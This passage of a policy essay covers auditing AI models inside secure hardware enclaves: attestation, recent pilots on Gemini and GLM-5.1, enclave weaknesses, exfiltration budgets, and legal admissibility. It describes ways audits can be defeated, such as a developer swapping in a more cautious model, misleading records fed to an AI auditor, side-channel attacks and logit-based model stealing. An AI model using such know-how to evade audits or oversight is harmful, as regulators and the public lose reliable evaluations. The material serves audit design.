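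Anyone could also ask the new regulator for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The law exempts confidential commercial information, which would cover most details of how a company trains its models, but might not cover a transcript with weapons instructions. Another exemption covers records whose release could endanger someone's physical safety, but only if the government compiled them for law enforcement, and records of a routine evaluation might not qualify. Congress should write an exemption for dangerous technical content into the bill and require the regulator to publish a description of whatever it withholds.

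## Running the audit on sealed hardware and limiting what leaves it

An auditor who tests a model on the developer's computers usually shows the developer the test questions, and the developer could train its next model to pass them. If the developer instead gives the auditor a copy of the weights, it has to trust the auditor not to lose them. A *secure enclave*, a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, can avoid both problems. The developer sends in the weights, the auditor sends in the questions, and only the results they agreed to release come out.

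### From agreement to result

Suppose an auditor wants to test a chatbot with 300 secret prompts about explosives. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the auditor could do this without showing the prompts to the chatbot's developer or seeing the model's weights.

They first agree on the program that will send the prompts to the chatbot and on what that program will return. The auditor can write it using a mock model, which accepts prompts in the same format as the real one but contains no secrets. One side then rents a computer with an enclave from a cloud company. As the customer, that side can switch the enclave off but cannot look inside it.

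Both sides then check which program the enclave is running, using a cryptographic proof called *attestation*. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into every chip, and the chip uses them to make a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can confirm a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, it takes a hash of each layer of software, from the firmware up to the audit program, and the chip signs a report listing the hashes. If somebody had added a line that sent the prompts to the developer, the hash would not match the expected one. Each side also supplies a random number for the report, so nobody can present an old report as a new one.

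The report also contains a new public encryption key, and the matching private key exists only inside the enclave. Once every hash matches, each side uses the public key to open an encrypted connection and sends its secrets, which only the software in the enclave can decrypt. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with another temporary key and destroys that key at shutdown. Even the computer's main operating system cannot read the memory, as Anthropic explains in a white paper with the security firm Pattern Labs. When both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs it, sends out the results and shuts down.

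Developers may not want to reveal the code that runs the model, because it can contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues therefore let either side black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list could include a function that multiplies two tables of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection.

### What the two sides still have to trust

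Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which controls the certificates and writes the lowest layers of software, whose code outsiders cannot read. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the manufacturer to read the secrets. For the other layers, they recommend *reproducible builds*. Anyone can turn the published source code into an identical program and compare the hashes, so even one outsider who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

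When Google and its partners tried the method on a Gemini model in 2026, they fell short of this standard. Google's software for running the model used proprietary functions that the team could not replace within the project, so the auditor could not inspect all of it or check it against an approved list. Outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds of the operating system. Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the attestation report. The auditor, a non-profit called AVERI, knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. This was reasonable for a first trial, but an auditor who suspected Google of cheating would need a verifier that Google did not run.

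Whoever runs the data centre also has an advantage, because enclaves are weakest against someone who can handle the machine. Designers have traded resistance to physical attacks for speed, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. Someone with the right key could fake an attestation report. The Gemini pilot used TDX, the same Intel technology that TEE.fail attacked.

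There is no sign that anybody attacked the pilot, and Google had little reason to, since it would have risked a scandal just to read some test prompts. A developer that stood to lose billions of dollars from an audit would have a stronger motive, so in that case the enclave should be in a guarded data centre that neither the developer nor the auditor controls.

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concluded in October 2025 that enclaves are not secure enough against a hostile administrator who targets a particular customer. It also found them very hard to use securely, partly because there are few mature tools for releasing secrets only after attestation. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) adds that attackers can exploit *side channels*, such as how long a computation takes or how much power it uses.

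Even with these weaknesses, an enclave protects well against carelessness. Without one, a developer who promised not to keep the auditor's prompts could still save them by mistake and later train a model on them.

Attestation also cannot show that the developer supplied the right weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, write that auditors know they are testing the correct weights, but this is true only if the auditors have a way to recognize them. A developer could load a more cautious version of its chatbot, and the enclave would test the wrong model. The program could record a hash of the weights, but somebody would have to compare it with a hash of the model that customers use.

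*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed audit results in a public registry, where users can check that the system they are using is the one that passed. That would require the developer to serve its customers from attested computers too. Testing from ordinary customer accounts, as in a black-box audit, is cheaper but gives weaker proof.

### What the pilots have tested

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for studying data without handing it over, ran a small trial in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AISI. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret tests. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the computation took only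 71 seconds of that. The auditor could see the model's full design, which a developer would normally want to hide.

The first pilot with real secrets came two years later. On August 27, 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes benchmarks. The prompts covered chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Google could not see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

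Flash Lite was a small, cheap member of a model family released in 2025, though Google calls it "frontier class". It ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 13 such chips just to hold them. Trask and colleagues describe the method in their technical report but do not give Gemini's scores.

Their diagram of the method shows only overall scores leaving the enclave. But in the pilot, AVERI decrypted Gemini's answers and its staff graded them. If Gemini gave any dangerous answers, the enclave hid them from Google but not from AVERI's staff, who then had to keep them secure. A court that wanted to contain weapons instructions would have to add protection for the decrypted answers.

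### Measuring the inside of a model

The evaluators in the Gemini pilot saw only prompts and answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argued that auditors also need to study a model's internals to find hidden risks. Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank where Farrell worked, has since helped develop a way to study them in an enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes the design.

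The auditor works through a standard measuring interface, which returns information about the model's computations without revealing the weights. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, Pour Demain's version lets the auditor:

- record activations
- alter them to see how the answers change
- trace which specialized parts of the model handle a text
- calculate input gradients

An auditor could do much of the white-box work that Casper and colleagues recommended in 2024, but could not train the model further.

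Everything the auditor wants to take away passes through a controlled exit, which restricts and records what leaves. The ICML design includes a formal threat model, which states precisely what each attacker could do, and an analysis of the risks that remain despite the controls. It also offers three setups, each dividing trust differently between the parties. The ICML paper describes the enclaves as ready for production use, but somebody still has to build and test the measuring interface, so its limits on leakage remain untested.

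Pour Demain has tried part of the approach on GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion weights, using AISI's measuring tool *vLLM-Lens*. The tool can handle models with a trillion weights, but so far it covers only the *residual stream*, the main set of activations that passes from layer to layer.

| Set-up | Extra time for GLM-5.1 in an enclave |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 6.7 percent |
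| Model with the measuring tool | 33.4 percent |

The tool slows the enclave by changing how the processors communicate. Graphics chips do most of a model's arithmetic, following instructions from the computer's central processor. Normally the chips replay a recorded sequence of instructions for each token. The tool has to copy activations along the way, so the central processor sends hundreds of separate instructions instead, and the enclave delays each one.

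But the tool adds more time than the enclave does. In another set of measurements that McCann-Sayles and Verma report, a task took 0.445 seconds without the tool or an enclave. With the tool, it took 1.567 seconds, about three and a half times as long, and running both in an enclave took 2.168 seconds. A tool that recorded only the layers an auditor needed could save much of that time.

Other estimates of how much enclaves slow computing or raise its price vary widely. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that the delay between tokens on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips rose by about 1 percent to over 100 percent. The increase was smallest with software adapted to enclaves and largest when the chips were handling few requests at once. Training ran 18 to 32 percent slower across the two generations of chips they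 tested. Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclave computing and supplied the system for Pour Demain's test, so it has an interest in showing that the slowdown is manageable, though it also published unflattering figures. The 2025 prototype in *Attestable Audits* ran in an enclave without graphics chips and cost 21.7 times as much as ordinary computing with them.

For most audits these costs are bearable. If computing accounted for $50,000 of a $500,000 audit, a 38 percent increase in computing costs would add $19,000. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than the hardware.

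Large models also raise a security problem because the chips running them constantly exchange data. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, do not encrypt the links between them, but Blackwell chips do. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1 on eight H200s, which was harmless because anyone can download that model, but a developer with a secret model would have good reason to insist on Blackwell.

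No public test has yet both protected a secret model and measured its internals. The Gemini pilot protected a secret model but did not give the evaluators its internals, while the GLM-5.1 test measured the internals of a model that was not secret. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that organizations use.

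The European Commission could help close that gap by using its AI Act powers to require access through an enclave. Officials from its AI Office were due to join a panel in Brussels in November 2026, where researchers would propose a European pilot, according to OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026).

### How long a leak would take

Limiting how much data leaves an enclave protects the model's weights because they are so large. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or a million megabytes. If the enclave releases at most 100 megabytes a day, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to get the model out, and by then it would be long obsolete.

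The limit has to be lower for smaller models. At 100 megabytes a day, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take 700 days to copy out. The limit also has to cover all the auditors together, since ten of them with 100 megabytes a day each could copy out the trillion-weight model in less than three years.

The same limit would not contain a dangerous text. Twelve kilobytes is enough for about 2,000 words of instructions, and more than 8,000 texts of that length would fit into one day's allowance. A lower limit hardly helps, because dangerous instructions can fit in any allowance large enough for a useful written report. Limits on printed pages have the same weakness, so somebody has to review the content of the text.

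A limit of 100 megabytes a day also does not stop an auditor from collecting the model's answers to train an imitation of it. At about four bytes per token, 100 megabytes of text contains 25 million tokens, so an auditor could take out 500 million tokens in 20 days. The developer should therefore set a much lower limit for the model's answers than for numerical results.

### What activations and logits can reveal

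Raw activations are too bulky to export in quantity. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 numbers of two bytes for every token:

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes per token

A 100-megabyte allowance would cover the activations for 76 tokens, roughly a short paragraph. An auditor who wants to study thousands of conversations must analyse the activations inside the enclave and export only a summary, such as the compressed activations in Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection experiment.

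But activations can also reveal the text that produced them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) proved that different texts almost always produce different activations in ordinary language models, and recovered the exact text from the activations. A file of activations from a conversation about nerve agents may therefore contain instructions for making them, although a reviewer who opened it would see only numbers. One layer's activations for a 3,000-token text take up about 49 megabytes, which is within the daily limit.

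An auditor should protect raw activations as carefully as the text they came from. Averaging and compressing activations removes information, which makes a leak less likely, and the 2025 proof does not cover the compressed version. The parties should still test how much of the text someone could recover from the compressed version before they treat it as harmless.

Logits can reveal part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the company's public service for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then restricted what their services returned. The method could not recover the other layers, which make up most of a model, but a developer still has reason to avoid exporting complete, precise logits when an auditor needs only the probability of a particular answer.

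| What leaves the enclave | Approximate size | Main danger | Sensible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict | 1 bit | Many verdicts together may reveal a secret | Limit the number of questions |
| Scores and averages | A few kilobytes | An average over very few cases may reveal one of them | Fix the format in advance and require a minimum number of cases |
| Logits for 100,000 possible tokens | 200 kilobytes per position | Details of the model's weights and design | Calculate the result inside, or release only a few rounded values |
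| Raw activations, all 80 layers | 1.3 megabytes per token | The original text; details of the model's design | Keep them inside and export a tested summary |
| The model's answers | 12 kilobytes for 2,000 words | Dangerous instructions; an imitation of the model | Have a person review the content, and limit the total |

A fixed format matters even for scores. If an auditor's program can return any number to 15 decimal places, someone could hide other information in the digits. Rounding a failure rate to a tenth of a percent removes most of those digits, and the auditor loses little useful information.

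### Who reviews the text

The person who reviews the model's answers should not work for the developer or the auditor. The developer may be able to work out the auditor's secret prompts from the answers, and the auditor would see the dangerous text that the limits on output were meant to withhold. An independent specialist could read the answers in a secure room and release only grades, as the neutral expert would for a chatbot transcript.

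Reading thousands of answers takes a long time, so a second AI model inside the enclave could grade them first. The specialist would then check a random sample of 50. If the specialist agreed with all the model's grades in that sample, the model's error rate would be below 6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. That limit is too high for an audit that depends on very rare failures, so the specialist would have to check every answer that the model graded as dangerous and a much larger sample of the others.

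### An auditor in a box

In a related proposal, the "auditor in a box", an openly available AI model reads a company's confidential records inside an enclave and returns only a verdict. The company and an outside party first sign a plan that specifies the records, the exact questions and the form of the answer. A basic working prototype has been released.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a developer trained a model on conversations from users who had opted out. The AI auditor could compare the training records with the opt-out list and answer only yes or no, so the regulator would never see the conversations. Limiting the auditor to one-bit answers protects text as well as model weights. At one answer a day, leaking a 12-kilobyte recipe (96,000 bits) would take 263 years.

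The verdict could still be wrong, so the proposal lets a company appeal an unfavourable one by submitting more evidence or a better question, which the model assesses inside the enclave. A public log records every failed appeal, to expose a company that keeps rewording its evidence until it gets the answer it wants. But only the company has a reason to appeal, because if the model misses a violation, the regulator sees a "no" and has no grounds to challenge it.

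Both sides can inspect an open model, which makes it easier to trust, but a dishonest company can also study its own copy and learn how to write records that mislead the model. *Agentic Witnessing*, a similar scheme, lets the outsider ask the AI auditor whether the records contain signs of such manipulation. That may catch clumsy attempts, but a manipulation that changed the auditor's first answer could change this one too. The prototype relied on outside AI services, so some confidential material would have gone to another company. Running the model in the enclave avoids this.

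The larger problem is that the company supplies the records. If an AI auditor had read the incomplete transcripts that OpenAI first gave METR and Redwood's investigators, it would have reached a verdict on only about 30 percent of the agents' activity. There would still have been cryptographic proof that the auditor had followed the plan. The designers suggest that a human evaluator with access to the company's systems regularly check that the box is connected to the real data.

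This method would be most useful to courts for finding evidence. A special master could use it to screen chat logs for weapons instructions without sending any of the logs to an AI provider.

### Whether a court could accept the result

An enclave can provide good evidence of where a result came from. Federal Rule of Evidence 902 lets a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic process produces accurate results, so a witness usually does not have to come to court to authenticate the record. A signed attestation report would support that certificate by identifying the program that ran. The other side could still challenge the certificate, for example by arguing that someone with access to the data centre had faked the report.

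Authenticating a test result is easier than showing that it isn't misleading. If an expert testifies that a chatbot gave usable instructions for an explosive in 2 percent of tests, the judge must decide under Rule 702 whether the expert used reliable methods. The other side will want to know what was in the prompts, who decided which answers were usable, and whether the developer supplied the right model, none of which an attestation report shows.

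A computer-generated verdict offered without an expert would be even harder to defend. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for public comment a draft Rule 707, which was meant to hold such evidence to the reliability standard for expert testimony. Even without a special rule, a judge would have good reason to reject a bare "yes" from an AI auditor if nobody could examine its reasoning and sources.

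The parties can avoid much of this trouble if they plan for a challenge before the audit. Both experts should approve the program and test it on harmless examples. The usual procedure deletes everything in the enclave at the end, which helps containment but leaves nothing to check, so each side should keep an encrypted copy of what it put in, along with its hash. With these copies, a court-appointed expert could repeat the test in a new enclave and read a sample of the answers in a guarded room.

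In a civil case, the two sides could agree in advance to accept the result, as they can with a neutral expert's grade. A prosecutor would have more difficulty, because the accused has a right to challenge the evidence. A defendant facing prison based on an enclave's output could cite *Pickett*, the New Jersey DNA case, to demand the audit program's source code, and could also argue that someone on the defence side must see the prompts and answers. The judge could restrict that access to a vetted expert, but should not accept attestation in its place.
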